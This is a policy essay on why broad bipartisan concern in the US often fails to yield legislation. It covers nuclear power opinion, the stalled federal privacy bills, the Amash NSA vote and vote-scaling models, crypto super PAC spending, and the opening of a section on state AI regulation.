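Gallup found 61% of Americans in favor of nuclear energy in March 2025, one point below the record high it measured in 2010. Newer surveys asked different questions. In 2026 Pew asked whether the federal government should encourage nuclear production, and Gallup asked whether the country should put more emphasis on it.

| Survey and question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
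|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2020: favor more plants | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Pew Research Center, spring 2025: favor more plants | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Pew Research Center, 2022: government should encourage | 42% | 32% | 10 |
| Pew Research Center, March 2026: government should encourage | 54% | 38% | 16 |
| Gallup, March 2025: favor nuclear energy | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Gallup, March 2026: more emphasis | 52% | 42% | 10 |

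The 2026 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Gallup's gaps of 28 points in 2025 and 10 points in 2026 are not directly comparable because the questions differ. Gallup also reported independents separately in 2025, but in 2026 it counted those who lean toward a party as members of it. This usually narrows a gap because leaners tend to be less partisan.

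In Pew surveys, support for more nuclear plants rose by about the same amount in both parties between 2020 and 2025, so the gap between them barely changed. The gap grew on a second Pew question, which asked whether the government should encourage nuclear production. Party predicts a voter's view of nuclear power as well as it did a few years ago, but much less well than sex does. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favored more plants, and men were more supportive than women in both parties.

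Nuclear power looks like common ground mainly because the parties are much further apart on other energy sources. In Gallup's 2026 survey, the gap between them was 59 points on wind and 49 on solar. *Nuclear Cognition*, a review by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, says that most people think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks and that few have strong opinions. That may be true of the technology in general, but many people have strong opinions about a plant nearby. Gallup (2026) found that 34% strongly opposed building one in their area and 18% strongly favored it. The parties split on the question, with 59% of Republicans in favor and 59% of Democrats against.

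Climate change is probably the main reason for the rise in support. When Pew asked supporters of more plants for their reasons, 40% said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, twice as many as gave any other reason. Among opponents, 44% cited safety. Someone who fears climate change more than a reactor accident has a precautionary reason to support building reactors, which makes it easier for Democrats to change their minds without giving up their environmental views. The party's 2020 platform included existing and advanced nuclear power among the zero-carbon technologies it supported.

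Worries about energy supplies may also have increased support for nuclear power. Gallup notes that gas prices were relatively low in 2016, the only year in which a majority opposed nuclear energy, and suggests that inflation since 2021 contributed to the recovery in support. A third explanation is demand from AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have pledged to support a large expansion of nuclear power, and technology companies want to revive closed plants, including Three Mile Island, to run data centers. But on Pew's question about government encouragement of nuclear power, the increase among Democrats came between 2022 and 2023, before most of those announcements. Data centers have given the nuclear industry rich new customers, but they are an awkward selling point because many local voters now oppose them.

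Politicians have gone further than voters. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with overwhelming support from both parties, and President Biden signed it. The act lowers the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay the NRC and directs the agency to work more efficiently, but it still requires a license. President Trump has since issued four executive orders to expand nuclear capacity, and a tax law he signed in July 2025 preserved many nuclear incentives. The parties could agree partly because they left the hardest question, where to put the plants, for later.

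### Nuclear power as an argument about AI

Both sides of the AI debate use nuclear power as a precedent. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He asserts that opponents of civilian nuclear power invented the precautionary principle to stop it, and that their success was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He argues likewise that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths that the technology would have prevented.

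People who worry about AI risk often cite nuclear inspection and licensing as successes. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. That month Altman also proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency license the most capable models.

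Andreessen is right that giving up nuclear power did harm. Where utilities burned coal instead, the air pollution killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have. But his argument also depends on precaution having caused the decline, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* takes a similar view to Andreessen's, arguing that overregulation largely destroyed the American industry. Regulation can make a plant more expensive. A utility borrows heavily to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it runs, so every year of hearings or redesign adds a year of interest. Regulation and cost are not rival explanations for the industry's decline, because some of the cost came from regulation.

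Much of the halt in American reactor construction had economic causes. Pietro Nivola, in a paper for Ifri, a French institute of international relations, attributes the halt to basic economics as well as political obstacles, and points out that construction paused in many other countries too. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the early 1970s than utilities had planned for, so they had less need for expensive new plants. Georgia's two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant, went through a simplified licensing process but still opened about seven years late and cost more than double the original estimate.

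The United States built reactors very quickly under federal licensing. All 94 reactors operating in 2025 needed a federal license, and 85 of them began running in the 1970s or 1980s. During the 1970s, the requirements became more demanding and changed more often during construction, and more people could challenge them. France also had safety regulators, but opponents there had fewer courts, states and committees to appeal to. Nuclear power came to supply about three-quarters of France's electricity, while its share in the United States has stayed at around a fifth. The record supports the claim that unpredictable rules made costly projects more expensive when utilities already had reasons to cancel them, which is a narrower claim than Andreessen's.

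The safety advocates' analogy to the IAEA also has problems. The agency's inspectors mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license power reactors. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, but no comparable measurement exists for how dangerous an AI model is. Advanced chips are perhaps the nearest equivalent to uranium, because developers need so many of them to train a frontier model. But once a model exists, copying it is far easier than producing more enriched uranium.

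The domestic history is even less reassuring. For the first two decades of American nuclear licensing, the agency in charge also had to promote the industry, and the congressional committee overseeing it shut out most critics. An AI regulator that depended on a few companies for its expertise could end up in a similar position. After Congress and the courts opened the nuclear system to outsiders, opponents could also use safety hearings to delay plants. Licensing frontier AI would give its opponents the same way to delay models, including people who mainly object to job losses or data centers and might oppose a model however safe it was.

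## Privacy and surveillance

The United States has federal privacy laws for medical records, financial data and children under 13, but no general law on what companies may do with personal information. Members of both parties have said for years that the country needs one. They wrote serious bipartisan bills in 2022 and 2024, but neither reached the floor of either chamber. Congress settled the labeling of genetically modified food in the same month that Vermont's labeling law took effect, but it has not reached a similar compromise on privacy, even though 22 states have passed privacy laws.

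### Two bills and two disputes

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would have barred companies from collecting or using more data than they reasonably needed to provide a service, except for 17 permitted purposes. It would also have let people see, correct and delete the data companies held on them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53–2 on July 20, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

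One of the two disputes that had blocked earlier bills was over preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Companies want a ceiling so that they can follow one set of rules nationwide, while states with strong laws want a floor.

The other dispute was over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law. Without it, they depend on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general to bring a case. Consumer advocates doubt that these agencies can pursue enough violations. Business groups expect lawyers to file weak cases in the hope of a settlement. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that consumers would do better if the FTC alone enforced the law.

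Bills written by one party took predictable sides on these questions, and the bipartisan bills traded one for the other.

| Bill | Written by | State privacy laws | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, 2021 | Senate Democrats | Overrides only weaker ones | Yes |
| Control Our Data Act, 2021 draft | House Republicans | Overrides them | No |
| ADPPA, 2022 | Both parties | Overrides them, with exceptions | Yes, after two years |
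| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Both parties | Overrides them, with exceptions | Yes, immediately |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | House Republicans | Overrides them broadly | No |

The ADPPA's sponsors made several concessions to keep the compromise intact. They preserved 16 categories of state law and a few specific statutes, including Illinois's law on biometric data. Before the committee vote, they also cut the delay on lawsuits from four years to two (WilmerHale, *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee*, 2022) and gave California's privacy agency the power to enforce the federal law.

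Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, was still not satisfied and tried to change the bill so that states could pass stronger protections. She and another California Democrat, Nanette Díaz Barragán, cast the only two committee votes against it (Hendrix 2022, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*). California officials then lobbied House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who declared that the bill "must continue to protect Californians" (Brookings, *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*). The Speaker largely controls what the House votes on, and the full House never voted on the bill.

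The bill also faced opposition in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, said it had "major enforcement holes" and wanted a stronger right to sue. The CCIA, a technology industry association, complained that the preemption clause left states too much room to regulate. The politicians who did most to stop the bill were Democrats who wanted more privacy protection than it offered. Many privacy advocates disagreed with them. In August 2022, 48 public interest groups urged Pelosi to move the bill forward and called it a "meaningful compromise".

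In April 2024 Cantwell joined Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who now chaired the House committee, in proposing the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It addressed much of Cantwell's objection by letting people sue as soon as the law took effect and by barring companies from using arbitration clauses to keep minors, or anyone who had suffered a "substantial privacy harm", out of court. In return, the draft did not expressly preserve the Illinois and California statutes that the ADPPA had protected, although people could still claim those states' remedies in some cases.

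Every witness at a House hearing that month agreed that the bill was the "best chance" for a general privacy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). But California's privacy agency still wanted a federal law that states could exceed, while the US Chamber of Commerce thought the bill's preemption of state law was too narrow and opposed the right to sue. Members raised neither dispute when a subcommittee approved the bill in May, as IAPP's *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act clears US House subcommittee* points out. Several complained about its provisions on children. A Democratic Speaker had held up the first bill, and this time House Republican leaders did so. McMorris Rodgers had scheduled a full committee vote for late June but canceled it after they made their opposition known.

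### Republicans write their own bill

House Republicans then started again without Democrats. A working group formed in February 2025 produced the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced in April 2026. All 11 sponsors listed in LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) are Republicans, and the bill was still in committee at the end of August.

The bill would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. Companies could collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that had welcomed the ADPPA, objected that this limit means little when a company writes its own list of purposes. The bill would not give people a right to sue, and the FTC and state attorneys general would have to give companies 45 days to fix a violation.

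The act would preempt any state law that "relates to" it. In *The SECURE Data Act*, lawyers at the firm Paul, Weiss say they think this could block even data breach claims based on court precedents. At a hearing in June, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and stop Californians from deleting their data from all brokers in one step. Republicans replied that a patchwork of state laws confuses businesses and leaves people in other states unprotected.

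The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, added an argument familiar from the AI debate. He said the country was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Some Republicans were uneasy with the bill. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's permission before sharing their data, and that Cliff Bentz of Oregon doubted that online consent meant much, since he scrolls past privacy policies and clicks "yes" himself.

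Congress has made more progress on protecting children online. In June 2026 key members of the House committee announced a bipartisan agreement on an internet safety bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). To reach the agreement, they had to address Democratic worries about state laws, so the preemption dispute persisted even on this narrower subject. In September a subcommittee postponed a proposed social media ban for children and instead advanced a Republican bill on consent for data use, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

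### States fill the gap

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia had followed by the summer of 2022, and 22 states had such laws by June 2026. They include Republican-run Utah and Texas and Democratic-run California and Maryland.

State legislators avoided the two disputes that divide Congress, over preemption and the right to sue. States cannot preempt one another's privacy laws. Their laws also generally leave out a right to sue, as FMG's *SECURE Data Act* notes, although California lets victims of data breaches sue. Leaving out that right makes a privacy law much easier for a Republican legislature and its business allies to accept.

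These state laws have in some ways made a federal one harder to pass. Each new law gives companies another reason to want preemption, but it also gives that state's members of Congress something to defend. Companies can probably tolerate differing privacy laws more easily than food manufacturers could tolerate Vermont's labeling rules, because changing a website's settings for users in one state is cheaper than printing separate boxes. California, the strictest state on privacy, also has far more influence in Washington than Vermont. It has dozens of House seats to Vermont's one, and in 2022 it also had the Speaker.

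### The Amash–Conyers vote

Congress divides differently over privacy from the government than over privacy from companies. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of hundreds of millions of Americans. The next month Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have barred the agency from using the Patriot Act, a 2001 antiterrorism law, to collect the records of people not under investigation.

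The House rejected it 205–217 after hurried lobbying by the White House. According to The Hill's *House rejects effort to curb NSA surveillance powers, 205-217*, 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it, and 134 Republicans and 83 Democrats voted against. The Republican Speaker, John Boehner, and the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, both voted no.

The vote on the Amash amendment is a well-known example of an ends-against-the-middle vote. The American Civil Liberties Union on the left and FreedomWorks on the right both urged members to vote yes. LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* (2013) analyzed the vote statistically and found that liberals were more likely to support the amendment, as were members far from the center in either direction. Once the analysis accounted for ideology, neither party nor seniority had a detectable effect. The seniority result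 counts against the popular view that outsiders had rebelled against the establishment, though the analysis left out first-term members.

However, ideology explains only part of the vote. Daily Kos' *Know your caucuses* (2013) called the left-to-right pattern in the votes "pretty weak". Members' earlier votes mattered too. Among those who had voted on the original Patriot Act, 85% of its opponents supported the amendment and 65% of its supporters opposed it.

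A Republican could support the Amash amendment and oppose the ADPPA without contradiction, because someone who distrusts federal power may want to restrain the NSA and also object to giving the FTC authority over private companies. Tom McClintock, a conservative from California, based his yes vote on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, in his *Vote Note on Amash Amendment to HR 2397* (2013). A liberal who voted with him might want both to restrain the NSA and to give the FTC authority over companies.

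### Why standard models misread these votes

Political scientists usually measure legislators' ideology by placing them on a line from left to right. They choose the positions that best account for all the votes, assuming that the chance of a yes vote either rises or falls steadily along the line. This works well when the left and right vote against each other, but it can misplace legislators when the two ends vote together.

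Take five imaginary legislators who vote on three privacy proposals. Ana is furthest left and Eve is furthest right.

| Legislator | True position | Add a right to sue | Compromise bill with preemption | Ban targeted advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | −1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cara | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dan | 1 | No | No | No |
| Eve | 2 | No | No | No |

The first vote fits a standard model because a single cut between Cara and Dan separates yes from no. On the compromise bill, Ana votes no because it overrides her state's stronger law, while Dan and Eve vote no because it allows lawsuits, so no single cut separates the two sides. If the model moves Ana between Cara and Dan, a single cut can separate yes from no on each of the two votes. But this makes Ana, the most left-wing member of the group, look like a moderate who leans right.

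Only Ana supports the advertising ban, which shows the mistake. No ordering of the five lets a single cut separate the yes votes from the no votes on all three measures. In a real legislature, though, a member who often votes against her party's compromises can end up near the center even if a few of her other votes are left-wing.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York who entered the House in 2019, often voted against Democratic bills that she considered too timid, alongside Republicans who considered them too liberal. As a result, DW-NOMINATE, a widely used set of scores, ranked her as more conservative than about 90% of House Democrats (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023, *Ends Against the Middle*).

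Their alternative keeps the single line but doesn't assume that support rises or falls steadily along it. For each vote, the model estimates the point where support is highest, and support falls with distance on either side. Suppose the compromise bill's point is −0.5. Ben and Cara are each 0.5 away and vote yes. Ana and Dan are 1.5 away, Eve is 2.5 away, and all three vote no. The other two votes fit if their points are far to the left, say at −3, with a wide range of support for the right to sue and a narrow one for the advertising ban. The model then fits all 15 individual votes, with Ana still at −2.

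The real model estimates probabilities rather than fixed cutoffs. It splits each answer in two, so that a no can come from the left or the right, and then adds the two kinds of no together to match the recorded vote. A single no is therefore ambiguous, and the model uses the member's other votes to infer which kind it was. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery applied the model to 846 House votes from 2019 to 2021, and it ranked Ocasio-Cortez and three of her allies as the most liberal members. Nearly 17% of roll calls in that Congress did not follow the steady pattern that standard models assume. When the researchers simulated votes that did follow it, their model and a standard one gave almost identical positions, with a correlation of 0.999.

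The Amash vote is less clear-cut than the votes that misplaced Ocasio-Cortez. Opposition was highest in the center, which the model can handle by swapping yes and no, but the two ends had overlapping reasons because both distrusted the NSA. A second line for trust in security agencies might explain the vote better than a single line on which the two ends vote alike. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found that their model can usually distinguish the two situations. They concede that it could confuse them if the second trait were more common at both extremes, as distrust of security agencies may well be.

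### Why shared concern does not produce a remedy

Politicians risk little by saying that companies or spies know too much about people. A bill has to specify whose law takes precedence and who can sue whom, and each choice loses supporters. Politicians can also look for a less risky way to show concern. On the evening of the Amash vote, the House voted 409–12 for a rival amendment from Mike Pompeo that left surveillance largely unchanged. Stanford CIS (2013) argued that the amendment gave members political cover to say they had responded.

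Without a federal privacy law, California keeps its own law and companies avoid a new wave of federal lawsuits. California's officials and the Chamber of Commerce want very different privacy laws, but each could reasonably prefer no federal law to the 2022 or 2024 compromise. They therefore form a blocking coalition without having to cooperate.

Surveillance reform succeeded when supporters of surveillance also needed a new law. The part of the Patriot Act behind the phone-records program expired in June 2015, and without new legislation they would have lost all of its powers. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection but let the NSA request specific records from phone companies. Vermont's deadline for labeling genetically modified food had a similar effect on the food industry a year later.

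AI policy has the same problem. If Congress does nothing, state AI laws stay in force and frontier developers need no federal license. The Senate kept that situation in place when it voted 99–1 in 2025 against limiting state AI laws, so the vote is weak evidence of what the 99 would accept instead. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon can both attack AI companies without agreeing on who should regulate them.

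## Cryptocurrency

Congress has not managed to pass a general privacy law, but in July 2025 it passed its first major law on cryptocurrency, with votes from 102 House Democrats. Less than three years earlier, the industry had been in disgrace. Crypto companies then spent heavily on elections, helping friendly candidates in both parties and attacking a few critics.

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send each other without a bank, because a network of computers keeps the record of who owns what. Bitcoin is the best known.

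### The early division and the collapse of FTX

Gary Gensler, President Biden's chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), treated most crypto tokens as securities, like company shares, and sued firms that traded them without registering. The firms replied that the SEC had never given them workable rules. They wanted a "market-structure" law that would put many tokens under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency they expected to be easier to deal with.

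The industry's best-known opponent in Congress was Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who wanted stricter rules against money laundering. Republicans were generally friendlier, but the parties had not fully divided on the issue. Donald Trump was skeptical at first, and some Democrats, such as Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, worked on bills that the industry liked. Many other Democrats had no strong view.

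The crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Runs on other crypto firms and the failure of two banks made crypto "politically radioactive", according to *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026). FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of that year's largest political donors. According to the Justice Department, FTX and its sister firm put $100 million of illegal corporate money into the 2022 elections through straw donors, who gave company money in their own names (LPE Project, *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections*). News coverage often described FTX as a Democratic donor, based on what Ferguson and colleagues say were incomplete counts.

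The scandal strengthened Warren's case, but her view did not become the Democratic position. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, joined a 60–38 Senate vote to overturn an SEC accounting rule that made it expensive for banks to hold crypto for customers (Fortune (2024)). Democrats Gary Peters and Mark Kelly also voted yes, though they had signed on to Warren's own crypto bill. DL News suggested that some senators were helping the banks, which wanted the crypto custody business for themselves. Biden vetoed the measure, but after the Senate vote, House Democratic leaders decided not to urge their members to oppose a much larger crypto bill (Fortune (2024)).

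### Fairshake in 2024

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, has one affiliate that supports Republicans, Defend American Jobs, and one that supports Democrats, Protect Progress. The Washington Times (2024) reported that their spending was aimed more at helping allies and removing opponents than at influencing which party controlled Congress.

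Most of the super PAC Fairshake's money came from three companies: the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Each gave $25 million within about a week in the spring of 2024, bringing Fairshake's total to $161 million (Rowe, 2024, *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake*). The Center for Political Accountability counted $134 million in industry spending on that year's elections (2026, *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs*). By late September, only the main super PACs for Trump and Kamala Harris had spent more than the crypto groups (Moore, 2024, *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate*).

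The advertisements seldom mentioned crypto. In California's Senate primary, Fairshake spent more than $10 million on ads accusing Katie Porter, a House Democrat close to Warren, of taking money from big business. In Ohio, Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million to help Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Democrat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Those ads were mostly about Moreno's life and conservative views. Bawn and colleagues' "electoral blind spot" explains why this made sense. Few voters knew or cared where a candidate stood on token registration, so the industry could use whatever message worked and still get a legislator who agreed with it.

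Protect Progress spent about $10 million each on two Democrats who won close Senate races, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Andreessen Horowitz also gave $750,000 to the Senate Democrats' main super PAC and $500,000 to the House Republicans' main super PAC, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024). Porter and Brown both lost. Fairshake said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". White (2026) recalled that statement in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, after Brown won a special election in 2026 against $64 million of industry spending.

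### The votes in Congress

In May 2024 House Democratic leaders declined to fight the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21), the market-structure bill that the crypto industry wanted. The House passed it, but the Senate never took it up. In 2025 House Republicans revived the idea as the CLARITY Act. Congress also considered the GENIUS Act, a narrower bill on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

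| Vote | Republicans | Democrats and independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22, 2024: FIT21 | 208–3 | 71–133 | 279–136 |
| Senate, June 17, 2025: GENIUS | 50–2 | 18–28 | 68–30 |
| House, July 17, 2025: GENIUS | 206–12 | 102–110 | 308–122 |
| House, July 17, 2025: CLARITY | 216–0 | 78–134 | 294–134 |

The House figures come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 22, 2024* (2024) and *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 17, 2025* (2025), and the Senate total comes from the Senate Periodical Press Gallery. Rand Paul and Josh Hawley were the only Senate Republicans who voted no, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes landmark cryptocurrency bill with Democratic help* (2025).

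GENIUS requires companies that issue stablecoins to hold a dollar in cash or short-term government debt for every dollar of tokens, as its sponsor, Bill Hagerty, explained in the Congressional Record. This regulation was a major victory for the industry, because companies expected legal status to bring them customers. The law also appeared to forbid interest on stablecoins, and Ferguson and colleagues think this persuaded banks not to fight it hard. An earlier attempt to bring up the bill failed 48–49 over Democratic concerns about the Trump family's crypto businesses (American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*).

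The same concerns have held up CLARITY. In January 2026, the Senate Agriculture Committee rejected an ethics amendment along party lines, and no Democrat voted to advance the bill (Fortune, 2026). The Banking Committee approved its version 15–9 in May, with support from two Democrats, Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks (Brave New Coin's *Senate Banking Committee Advances CLARITY Act in 15-9 Vote*). Banks objected because crypto firms had found ways to pay customers "rewards" that looked much like the forbidden interest. In July, Republicans offered limits on officials profiting from crypto, but skeptics thought the limits were full of loopholes. By then Schumer had told Democrats to campaign on Trump's alleged corruption, which made it awkward for them to vote for the bill, according to Fortune's *Hopes for key crypto bill fade amid delays* (2026).

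On September 15 the Senate voted 49–50 on taking up CLARITY, short of the 60 votes supporters needed (Stablecoin Insider's *CLARITY Act Cloture* (2026)). The bill was still pending on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026), and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

Fairshake's bipartisan approach has also annoyed Republicans, who had passed the industry's bills. In May 2026 they were "increasingly frustrated" that Fairshake had not committed its $165 million to helping them keep Congress (Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026)). Some donors agreed. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, founders of the exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 but nothing for 2026, and instead put more than $21 million into a new PAC, as White reported.

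### How much did the money cause?

The most detailed evidence comes from Ferguson and colleagues, who counted the crypto money that went to each of 212 House Democrats from the 2022 election cycle through July 2025. They included outside spending for a member and subtracted spending against. They tested whether this money predicted votes on GENIUS and CLARITY, controlling for ideology and for the district's income and Hispanic population. More conservative Democrats and those from richer or more Hispanic districts were more likely to vote yes. The researchers suspect that the Hispanic result reflects claims that crypto makes it cheaper to send money to relatives abroad. A member's age, margin of victory and Trump's share of the district's vote made no difference.

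Money did predict votes on GENIUS. In simplified form, with p as the probability of a yes vote, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = other factors + 0.002 × crypto money in thousands of dollars

For a Democrat otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, receiving $10,000 of crypto money is associated with a rise in the probability of a yes vote from 50% to 50.5%. The probability is about 55% with $100,000 and about 88% with $1 million. But 55% of House Democrats received less than $10,000, and 80% received less than $100,000. Even if the whole relationship were causal, direct support could have changed few of the 102 Democratic votes. On CLARITY, the relationship was about half as large and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

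The relationship is also unlikely to be entirely causal, because donors choose people who already agree with them. Crypto executives gave Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who co-sponsored GENIUS, $85,300 in 2023 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*. Lummis had already supported the industry for years. Crypto firms also choose whom to help partly by grades from an advocacy group, Stand With Crypto, which planned to base sitting members' next grades mainly on their votes on the 2025 bills (Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*). Donations based on those grades would correlate with the votes even if they had not influenced them.

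Three of the same researchers handled this problem better in an earlier study. They tracked which Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 later voted to weaken them. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9% higher odds of switching. A similar study of members who voted on both FIT21 and CLARITY would be more informative than the present one.

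The totals for those two bills suggest that Democratic support changed little. About 35% of voting House Democrats supported FIT21 in May 2024, before Brown's defeat and most of Fairshake's spending. About 37% supported CLARITY fourteen months later. GENIUS got 48%, but it was a narrower bill. Trump's family had entered the crypto business in the meantime, which gave Democrats a new reason to vote no, so support might have fallen without Fairshake's spending.

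The election results are weak evidence too. Porter finished third, about 16 points short of a place in the general election, and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had given $5 million to a super PAC supporting Adam Schiff, who won. Brown, a Democrat, lost by less than four points in Ohio, which Trump carried by eleven. He might have won without the $40 million spent against him, but 2024 was a bad year for Democrats. Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its races that year, but White points out that it spread small sums among candidates who were certain to win, which raised the percentage and rewarded loyal members at little cost.

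Fairshake's reputation for winning can still change votes, and the statistical model would miss this effect almost entirely. Suppose a Democrat in a safe seat votes for GENIUS because she fears a $10 million primary campaign like the one against Porter. She would appear in the data as a yes vote with no Fairshake spending on her race. This reputation probably matters more than direct contributions, though the evidence is mostly what politicians and lobbyists tell reporters.

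Fear of the industry's election spending did not always win Democratic votes. On the day of the GENIUS vote, the House also voted to bar the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar. Crypto companies and banks both strongly opposed a government competitor, yet only two Democrats voted for the ban. Election money seems to have most influenced Democrats who had no settled view and whose leaders left them free to choose.

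### What passed into AI politics

The first crypto money in AI politics supported people worried about AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety research. His FTX Future Fund committed more than $100 million in 2022 to causes including AI safety, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company founded by people who took AI risk seriously. He also funded a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an Oregon Democrat who had worked on AI governance. Its ads included little about that work, and Flynn lost his 2022 primary. FTX's bankruptcy ended the funding, but opponents of AI regulation still bring up FTX's connection to AI safety.

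The donors who built Fairshake, by contrast, opposed strict rules for AI. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, was a founding donor of Leading the Future, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This super PAC started in August 2025 to support candidates who favor light national rules for AI. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is a former Schumer aide who had advised Fairshake. Leading the Future also copied Fairshake's structure, with one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the two groups' shared method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules and rewarding allies in both parties.

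Coinbase and Ripple paid for much of Fairshake because their businesses depended on crypto law, while Leading the Future relies on OpenAI's president and investors. Andreessen Horowitz invests in both industries and holds the same view of regulation in each, so it is the clearest case of a pro-innovation donor applying an older position to AI.

Fairshake also never faced a super PAC of similar size that wanted stricter crypto rules. A Democrat who sided with Warren could expect an expensive attack and very little help. Leading the Future, however, had a rival within months in Public First, a network that supports tighter AI rules. Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. A candidate who angers one group of AI donors can now hope for money from the other.

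## State AI laws and California's SB 1047

The donors behind Leading the Future want national AI rules partly because state legislatures have been writing their own. When the states began writing these rules, Republican and Democratic legislators were about equally worried about AI but disagreed about how strictly to regulate it.

### Shared worries, different remedies

In December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey on AI. Only 129 offices in 44 states answered, about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Legislators who answered probably also cared more about AI than their colleagues did, so the results are only a rough guide.

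Among those who answered, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Among Republicans, 53% preferred less formal oversight and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

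Local officials showed a similar pattern after ChatGPT made AI widely known. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials in both parties expected similar harms from AI, but Democrats were generally more supportive of specific policies. Both surveys dealt mostly with harms such as surveillance and bias, so they provide little evidence of how officials viewed loss of control.

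### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state AI laws from 2019 to 2022. They identified four "partisan triggers" that can turn an AI bill into a party fight: how its sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies or testifies, and which policy subsystem the bill falls under.

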